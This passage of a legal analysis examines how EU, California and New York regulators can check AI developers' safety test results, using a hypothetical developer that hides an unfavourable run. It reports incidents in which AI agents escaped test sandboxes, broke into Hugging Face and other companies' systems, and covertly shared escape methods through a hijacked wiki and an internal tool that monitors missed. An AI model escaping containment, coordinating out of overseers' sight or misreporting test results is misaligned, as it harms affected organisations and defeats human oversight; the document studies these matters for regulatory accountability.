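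CCIA Europe opposed the direct appointments, arguing that the panel's job is to advise and raise alerts, and that the Act does not task it with testing models. The legal argument is weak, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "from the scientific panel". The worry about impartiality is better founded, because an expert who had voted to alert the office that Merrow-3 was dangerous might be reluctant to conclude, after testing it, that it was not. Nothing in the regulation prevents such an appointment, but the Commission could easily avoid the problem by choosing testers who had not taken part in the alert.

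Every appointed expert must be independent of all AI providers. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, previous appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential, and remain independent throughout the appointment.

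The Commission can appoint an expert who worked for a developer during the look-back period if it is satisfied that the expert is independent. If a biologist finished a paid project for Merrow eight months before the evaluation and one for a rival 14 months before, the Commission must consider the Merrow contract and may consider the rival's, because 12 months is only a minimum. Uuk thought the draft's criteria were too narrow because they focused on contracts and left out research grants, donated computing time and advisory board seats. The adopted criteria have the same focus, though "shared resources" might cover some computing arrangements.

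Other EU agencies consider older ties. The European Medicines Agency bars people employed by drug companies in the previous three years from its scientific committees, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the previous five. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, and many of them work for developers, so Uuk proposed delaying similar rules and letting experts come directly from industry until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert automatically, and older ties to the provider under evaluation would count for up to three years. He also proposed banning experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment ends. The Commission adopted neither the automatic exclusion nor the ban, so an expert who tested Merrow-3 in March could accept a job at Merrow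 in May, and the prospect of that job might lead them to test the model less strictly.

Providers can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. (The regulation cites the wrong paragraph here, but the meaning is clear.) The Commission may also end an appointment if changes in an expert's circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

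CCIA Europe wanted to stop the same expert from testing competing companies' models, because secrets could leak from one company to another. The regulation does not prohibit this. The concern has some merit, but an expert who had tested four companies' models would also be better placed to notice that a fifth company's test was unusually easy.

### Can the Commission rerun the developer's own test?

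To repeat Merrow's virology test exactly, the office would need the version of Merrow-3 that Merrow tested, the 200 questions, the scaffold, and the program that marks the answers, which consists of a second AI model and its instructions. Article 92 covers Merrow-3, but it is much less clear that it covers the other items.

Merrow could point out that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The implementing regulation also refers to all the elements of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. A list of questions is not an element of Merrow-3, because the model would work exactly the same if Merrow deleted the list. BSA made a similar argument about hosting, that access to a model does not mean access to other companies' infrastructure.

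The Commission would reply that Article 92 also mentions "technical means and tools", and that Merrow's researchers use the questions, scaffold and marking program every day, so employee-level access should include them. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because Article 2 is about access to models, and "all levels of access" most naturally means everything employees can do with the model, not everything on their computers. An implementing regulation also cannot enlarge the powers in the Act, as CCIA Europe pointed out in its objection to interim measures, so Article 2 cannot add the test set if Article 92 does not cover it.

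Article 92 is most likely to cover the scaffold, because it is source code and a tool through which people use the model. It is least likely to cover the questions, and the marking program falls somewhere in between. If the marker is an unreleased model such as Merrow-2b, the Commission might need separate grounds to demand access to it, because the "model concerned" is Merrow-3. The Commission could have biologists mark the answers instead, but then it would no longer be repeating Merrow's test exactly.

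Article 91 avoids most of this difficulty. It covers any additional information necessary to assess compliance, and a set of questions is plainly information. The code for the scaffold and the marker probably is too, since the implementing regulation lists source code among the kinds of "information" that a provider may submit in its defence. The Commission would therefore be safest demanding the test materials under Article 91 and the model under Article 92. A compliance check already requires the office to gather information first, so asking for the materials at that stage need not add much time.

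Two obstacles would remain. First, code that Merrow sends as a file may depend on its internal software and fail to run elsewhere. The Commission could then demand access to the hosting infrastructure under Article 92 and run the test there, and if Merrow refused to let the code run, the Commission could cite the rule against impeding constraints. Second, the power in Article 91 is tied to checking compliance, so if the office were only investigating a systemic risk, Merrow could argue that its test set was outside the scope of the request. In practice, the office could usually answer that it was also checking whether Merrow had met its duty to evaluate and reduce that risk.

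Article 92 does not prevent the office from using a developer's test once it has the materials, because it allows "evaluations" without requiring that they be new. The combined route therefore looks lawful, but no court has ruled on it, and a provider with a secret test set would have a strong incentive to litigate. A rerun would also be impossible if Merrow had deleted the version it tested, and the Commission has no express power to order a model provider to preserve a tested version.

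Article 74 gives the authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, a more explicit right to see test data than Article 92 does, but a more conditional right to see source code. They are entitled to full access to a system's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test it, where this is relevant and necessary to their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

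Merrow's lawyers would cite this difference, because lawmakers expressly gave officials access to test data in Article 74 but not in Article 92. The Commission's best answer is that Article 92 didn't need to mention test data because Article 91 already allowed it to ask for any necessary information. That answer supports the combined route but does little to show that Article 92 would be enough by itself.

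### Whether any test has begun

No Article 92 evaluation appears to have begun by early December 2026. The Commission could be conducting one without saying so, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires it to announce an evaluation or publish the findings. Uuk had asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed but did not get them.

The Commission's publications suggest that it was still collecting information. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the Commission published on 25 November, describes questions that the panel contributed to requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. It mentions neither a qualified alert nor a test of a model. The panel was still deciding what to do first on topics including evaluations. The office has meanwhile appointed a lead scientific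 adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

These incidents could also expose a limit to the Commission's power to test models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If a provider's duties did not extend to a version it had never put on the market, the Commission would find it harder to demand access, even if that version had caused the incident.

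### Embedded evaluations

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop, planned for January 2027, on a more continuous kind of testing called "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see training data, monitoring systems, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, and hear about new training methods in advance.

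Embedding evaluators with a provider resembles the employee-level access in Article 2, but it would be difficult to order under Article 92. An access decision must state a purpose and a deadline, while embedded evaluators are there partly to find problems that nobody knew to ask about. They would also talk to staff, and access to a model does not include a right to question the people who built it. Providers might accept embedded evaluators voluntarily, or use them to help meet their own duty to evaluate models under Article 55. The call for participants does not settle the legal basis.

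The office had already held a workshop in July on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organizations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence from providers. The January workshop will consider whether embedded evaluators need further qualifications, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

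The office also asks what evaluators should be free to publish about their methods, their findings and any access the company refused, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report. Without a right to publish, an embedded evaluator who found a serious flaw might be able to tell only the company.

An evaluator who spent six months inside Merrow would have a fair chance of finding the 66% run that Merrow left off its list. An official who could only request information might never learn about it. But spending that long at Merrow could also make the evaluator more sympathetic to its engineers and more inclined to accept their explanations. The office has listed rotation of evaluators and cooling-off periods among the safeguards that the workshop may discuss.

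## The first EU information requests in 2026

So far the AI Office has used its new powers to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. By early December both companies had replied, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of them.

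### The August requests

The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported, citing a spokesman, that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The companies did not all get the same questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, while the questions about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, also wrote that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. So probably fewer than 30 companies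 had to answer questions about safety.

Virkkunen said some providers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A developer that got no request may have answered the same questions informally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them.

The safety questions covered three subjects. The first was digital and physical security. Virkkunen said the main concern was preventing people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She later told the Act's scientific panel that the office also wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The second was how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. The third was how developers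 monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright questions went to a narrower group of developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

The question about external evaluation is the most relevant to checking a developer's results, but it concerns the company's general practice. Nobody has reported that the office asked for the transcripts, settings or scores of a particular test. If Merrow received this request, it could describe its arrangements with outside testers without sending any answers from its virology evaluation. The office could at least check that description by asking the testers.

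AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and a company that ignores both risks a fine. Article 91 does not require the Commission to ask twice, so sending a second request before imposing a fine appears to be the Commission's choice, and a company could not safely count on it.

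The office also gained new ways to find out when an answer is wrong. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee who knew that Merrow had left a test run out of its reply would now have an official place to report the omission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already attributed the intrusion to an AI agent but did not know which model powered it. According to Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the OpenAI models were looking for the solutions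 to a benchmark. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before disclosing the hacks publicly, officials told Reuters. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quoted one official as saying that the companies would supply more information and that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally". The Commission did not yet have the power to compel them to answer.

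OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack under the Act's rules on serious incidents. But it filed no formal report on an episode in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this after independent security researchers revealed the episode in September. The researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

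News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed earlier that month that a report had been filed. Both could be partly right if OpenAI filed late. The incident dated from the spring, and Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

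Companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. If so, the AI Office could not assume that the reports it had received covered every serious incident.

### The October requests and the November questions

On 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The AI Office had decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient and had sent each a request for information. It has not said publicly what was missing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the best indication. It cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

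Virkkunen's speech in Dublin that day is weaker evidence of what the October letters contained, because she may well have been describing the August requests. She listed the subjects of those requests (security, external evaluation and monitoring), and she named neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, as Constantin pointed out. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) nevertheless presents the speech as her disclosure of the October requests to the two companies.

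Five days earlier, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and whether developers can still monitor new models. The Commission raised the same concern about monitoring in its next questions to the companies.

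In November the Commission asked both companies for additional information. Uuk summarized the questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

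The first question suggests that the office did not assume the known incidents were the only ones. But even an honest reply to the Commission could omit incidents the company had not noticed. Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, describes how copies of the model turned an internal software tool into a message board for sharing ways out of the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system missed this, and staff found out roughly two months later while dealing with an unrelated outage. A regulator would therefore need to know how well a company's monitoring works before relying on its count of incidents.

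Reports of these requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although other developers have had similar problems. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission may have questioned Google informally.

### Where the cases stood in December

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account, published two days later, proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed much less, telling Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

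Bloomberg's report is plausible because the Commission had by then asked for information more than once. But the Commission can prepare a case without opening one, and opening one would not mean it had found a breach.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence in Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

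Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55, applies to providers of models on the market, but OpenAI had not released the model and the evaluation was internal. He considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He contrasts the Act with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents in test flights as well as in certified operations.

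DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, disputes the factual premise. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. This argument is good for that model but weaker for the unreleased one. If the unreleased model did most of the damage, OpenAI could argue that the released model's part was not in itself a serious incident. Anthropic's position would similarly depend on which Claude models were involved and whether customers could already use them.

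The Commission told Soares that the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control, apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This reading fits the exemption reasonably well when a company later releases the model, since the company then has to answer for risks it should have assessed earlier. It is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market.

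The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of such a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide legal certainty. And if every internal test counted as placing a model on the market, an exemption for testing before release would cover little.

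An accidental escape does not fit the exception for real-world testing well, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines real-world testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. Risto Uuk made a more general argument to MLex, that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. On this reading, the exemption protects research and does not cover a break-in at another company, because that is no longer research. This seems the more sensible result, although a court would have to reach it by interpretation.

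*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not settled what the office can do about a model before its release, because the Act is product legislation and its concepts centre on placing a product on the market.

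The Commission might be able to avoid the dispute. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models, so the Commission could ask whether the weaknesses behind the escapes also affected how they assessed and protected those models. Both have signed the Code of Practice, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators scrutinize their promises to reassess risks and add safeguards after serious incidents. But to fine either company, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not only of the code.

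The companies could also argue that they cannot be fined for conduct that predates the European Commission's enforcement powers. Providers had to comply with these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as weak containment that nobody had fixed or an incident that a company had still not reported.

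Experts also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Article 93 covers restricting, withdrawing and recalling models. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office's greatest power is to impose fines, but he was wrong to say that it cannot restrict models from the European market. Restriction, withdrawal and recall do little about a model that is not on the market. Pandit noted that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using another. He suggested that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem.

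The dispute also affects ordinary evaluation records. The Commission can ask for Merrow's tests of Merrow-3 because that model is on the market. Suppose Merrow also tests Merrow-4, gets an alarming score and keeps the model for its own engineers, who use it every day. If the exemption covers Merrow-4, the company could refuse to hand over that test.

### Checking the replies against the model

The Commission's statement in December that it had "only sent requests" suggests that it had not tested either company's answers on a model. Such a test would help with only some of the questions:

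| Question | Evidence that could check the answer | Would testing the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents happened? | The developer's logs, reports from affected organisations, whistleblowers | Very little |
| Where was the EU affected? | Records of the systems that the models reached | No |
| Can models break out of the test environment? | The environment's design and the results of attempts to escape | Yes, if the tester can use the same environment |
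| Are new models harder to monitor? | Samples of what the monitoring caught and missed | Yes |
| How much access do outside evaluators get? | Contracts and the evaluators' own accounts | No |

To answer the third question, the office would need the developer's test environment as well as its model, because a model that stayed inside the Commission's own sandbox might still escape from OpenAI's. The Commission's power to demand access to hosting infrastructure might extend to the sandbox, but the research exemption could block this if the model were unreleased. The office could instead test a released model in the same environment, though a weaker model might not find the exit that the original found.

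In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office could also check OpenAI's account without access to the company's models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and, according to Axios, reconstructed more than 17,000 records of what the agents did. The Office could compare these records with OpenAI's account and ask about any action that appears in only one. Article 91 lets the Office request information only from the provider of the model concerned, so Hugging Face would have to share its records voluntarily.

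## California's published summaries and ban on false statements

The EU's AI Act might not cover Merrow's tests of Merrow-4, the model it keeps for its own engineers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does cover models that a developer uses only internally, though it demands much less than the AI Office can. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires risk summaries but includes no power to inspect the tests behind them.

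### What the public and the state receive

A large frontier developer has to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier framework | The public | Yearly review; any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
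| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside testers and the risks from internal use. The Act sets no minimum standard for most of these, so a developer could describe its approach to outside testers by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

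Every frontier developer's transparency report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. (A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.) Developers can put all of this in a system card. Merrow could probably cover its virology test in three sentences, saying that it asked Merrow-3 about failed experiments, that the model scored 48% against a threshold of 65%, and that no outsider took part. The Act does not require Merrow to give the number of attempts, the marking method, sample answers or the results of other runs.

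Merrow may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a document. Merrow's transcripts were never in the summary, so SB 53 would not stop Merrow from deleting them a month after release.

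The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the confidential documents, which are exempt from California's public records law. If Merrow assesses the catastrophic risks of using Merrow-4 inside the company, it has to send the agency a summary. The state would then at least know that the assessment exists, while the AI Office might not know. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Assembly committee analysis of the late amendments.

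Those amendments also narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face hack may not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that swapped messages on a hidden board had met that definition.

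### When a statement breaks the law

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Merrow's announcement that Merrow-3 "remains below our risk threshold" would probably be misleading if its managers knew that an earlier version had scored 66% with web search and had no good reason to disregard that run. The published 48% would still be accurate. If the marking program had wrongly failed 38 answers and nobody at Merrow knew, the company could show good faith, but it would also have to show that its belief was reasonable. A court might ask why no biologist had read a sample of the answers. The announcement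 would be hardest for the state to challenge if Merrow had never tried web search, because there is no agreed standard for how much effort a developer must make.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. The late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

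That exception covers only statements. A developer that broke its own framework because it sincerely misread it cannot rely on the exception, though it could still argue that its reading was correct.

### How the state can reach the test records

SB 53 does not let any state body demand test records, question a developer's staff or run a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act gives it no right to see the underlying logs. The Attorney General enforces the Act by suing, and has to gather evidence using powers from outside the Act, which it leaves intact.

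The Attorney General's main power is the investigative subpoena. California's Government Code lets him demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. He could subpoena Merrow's transcripts, settings and discarded runs if they were relevant to a possible violation and Merrow still had them.

A subpoena for documents doesn't give the state a right to test the model. The state has a better chance of testing it after suing, because California's rules for discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, let each side ask to inspect, test or sample the other's electronic data. The state could argue that a model's weights are electronic data. Merrow would object that running the model was unnecessary or endangered its secrets, and a judge would have to decide.

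### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

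OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, which said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

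Repeating OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would not settle this, because OpenAI's defence did not depend on the cyber score. The state would need to establish four other things:

- **Which document was binding.** SB 53 penalizes a breach of the framework that a developer adopts under the Act, so the state would have to show that this was the one OpenAI had broken.
- **What the rule meant.** The published text matters most. Emails and drafts from before the release would show whether OpenAI's staff already read the rule as requiring autonomy, or adopted that reading when the model was ready to ship.
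- **How autonomous the model was.** OpenAI's own test results would help, as would an independent evaluation of the model that customers could use.
- **Which safeguards were running on release day.** Only OpenAI's deployment records could show this reliably.

If the emails showed that staff had expected to need the safeguards and then dropped them to meet a launch date, OpenAI's defence would look weak. If they showed that staff had interpreted the published wording consistently from the start, the dispute would be about whether the wording could support that interpretation. An auditor with access to the company's files could probably answer most of this in a few weeks, but the Midas Project had only the published documents.

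The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint since. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the Act only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and communicate honestly about it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and found the newer one weaker. In the older framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, while in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models used internally,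 whereas the newer one mostly covers models released to others.

A complaint like the Midas Project's would now be harder to bring if the broken promise appeared only in the older document. OpenAI could still violate the ban on misleading statements if it falsely told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework. The state could also ask whether the new framework adequately covers internal use, one of the ten subjects SB 53 requires it to address.

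### The investigation of OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September 2026. He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

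Bonta also has influence over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors, because a nonprofit controls OpenAI and the Attorney General supervises charitable assets in California. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he agreed not to object in return for the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under this agreement, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the model is below OpenAI's risk thresholds.

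The agreement gives Bonta regular contact with the company but no explicit right to its evaluation records. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must provide "timely information about its operations". He could use a meeting to ask what test results the safety committee saw before a release. Relevant records may exist, because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested delays to two models and asked for more data on other occasions. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff. If OpenAI refused to answer, Bonta could take a dispute under the agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court.

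Bonta has instead sued under other laws. He filed the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in that court on 16 November. Its title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

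The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not a court order to change how a company tests its models, and its ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge a statement that was likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or connect the statement to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

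Bonta's subpoenas have produced mixed results. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The European Commission was asking for similar figures in November. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and supplied mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesman told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit concerned a challenge common to every major AI lab. The court has not yet decided who is right.

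The state's best public evidence about oversight may have come from OpenAI itself. As Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". That would be difficult to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. The law is meant to increase transparency, but other developers may conclude that publishing a candid account of a failure helps the state to sue them.

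Bonta is also building an AI accountability unit. Specialists could help his lawyers request the right records and notice omissions in the replies. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI's nonprofit to reimburse the Attorney General for reviewing certain corporate changes, such as a sale of control, but generally not for examining evaluations.

### Does the ban deter false statements?

The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to be honest. The maximum penalty for one false statement is $1 million, while a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, and delaying a major release by a week could cost far more. A developer might face several penalties if a court counted each repetition of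 a false claim separately, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.

Even so, the developer's own staff can nearly always inspect the test, because they ran it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General. The ban makes this protection more useful, because an engineer who knew that Merrow had hidden the 66% run would need only reasonable cause to believe that Merrow had made a misleading statement, not proof that Merrow-3 was dangerous. The state would also know from her report which file to subpoena.

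If Merrow fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. Merrow would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates on what they have done about them.

This protection has gaps. The late amendments removed contractors, so a biologist whom Merrow hired to write questions might not be covered. Staff in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not leaks to a newspaper. It also gives whistleblowers no share of the penalty, even though they may risk a well-paid career by reporting. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized account of the reports he has reviewed, which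 should give some idea of whether employees use the law.

Lawsuits can also expose a false statement long after a release. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as the state's case. Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalties, and under the Unfair Competition Law they must show that they lost money or property. If they can, they can seek internal records through discovery. A manager at Merrow deciding whether to leave out the 66% run therefore has to consider that opposing lawyers may later read her email explaining the decision.

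These threats should discourage lies that several employees know about and that leave written traces. They do much less to prevent tests that were too easy, or that nobody tried hard to make the model pass, because the staff may honestly believe the results. The ban could even encourage developers to publish less detail, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that might prove false. New York's law goes further by requiring large developers to keep records of their tests.

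## New York's test records and new supervisory office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, included a duty to keep test records when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The state repealed that duty three months later, and the act takes effect without it on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, as in California, and send other summaries and reports to a new state office.

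### The duty in the original Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version Hochul signed first, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their risk assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. If Merrow had sold Merrow-3 from February 2027 to February 2029, it would have had to keep the record of its virology test until February 2034.

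A developer had to record this information only "as and when reasonably possible", and only for tests "used in" an assessment. Merrow could have argued that it never used the run in which an earlier version scored 66%. The state could have replied that a company uses a result when it looks at it and decides to set it aside. It is also unclear whether "test results" meant the model's full answers or just the score. If Merrow kept only the score, someone could still repeat the procedure, but nobody could re-mark the original answers.

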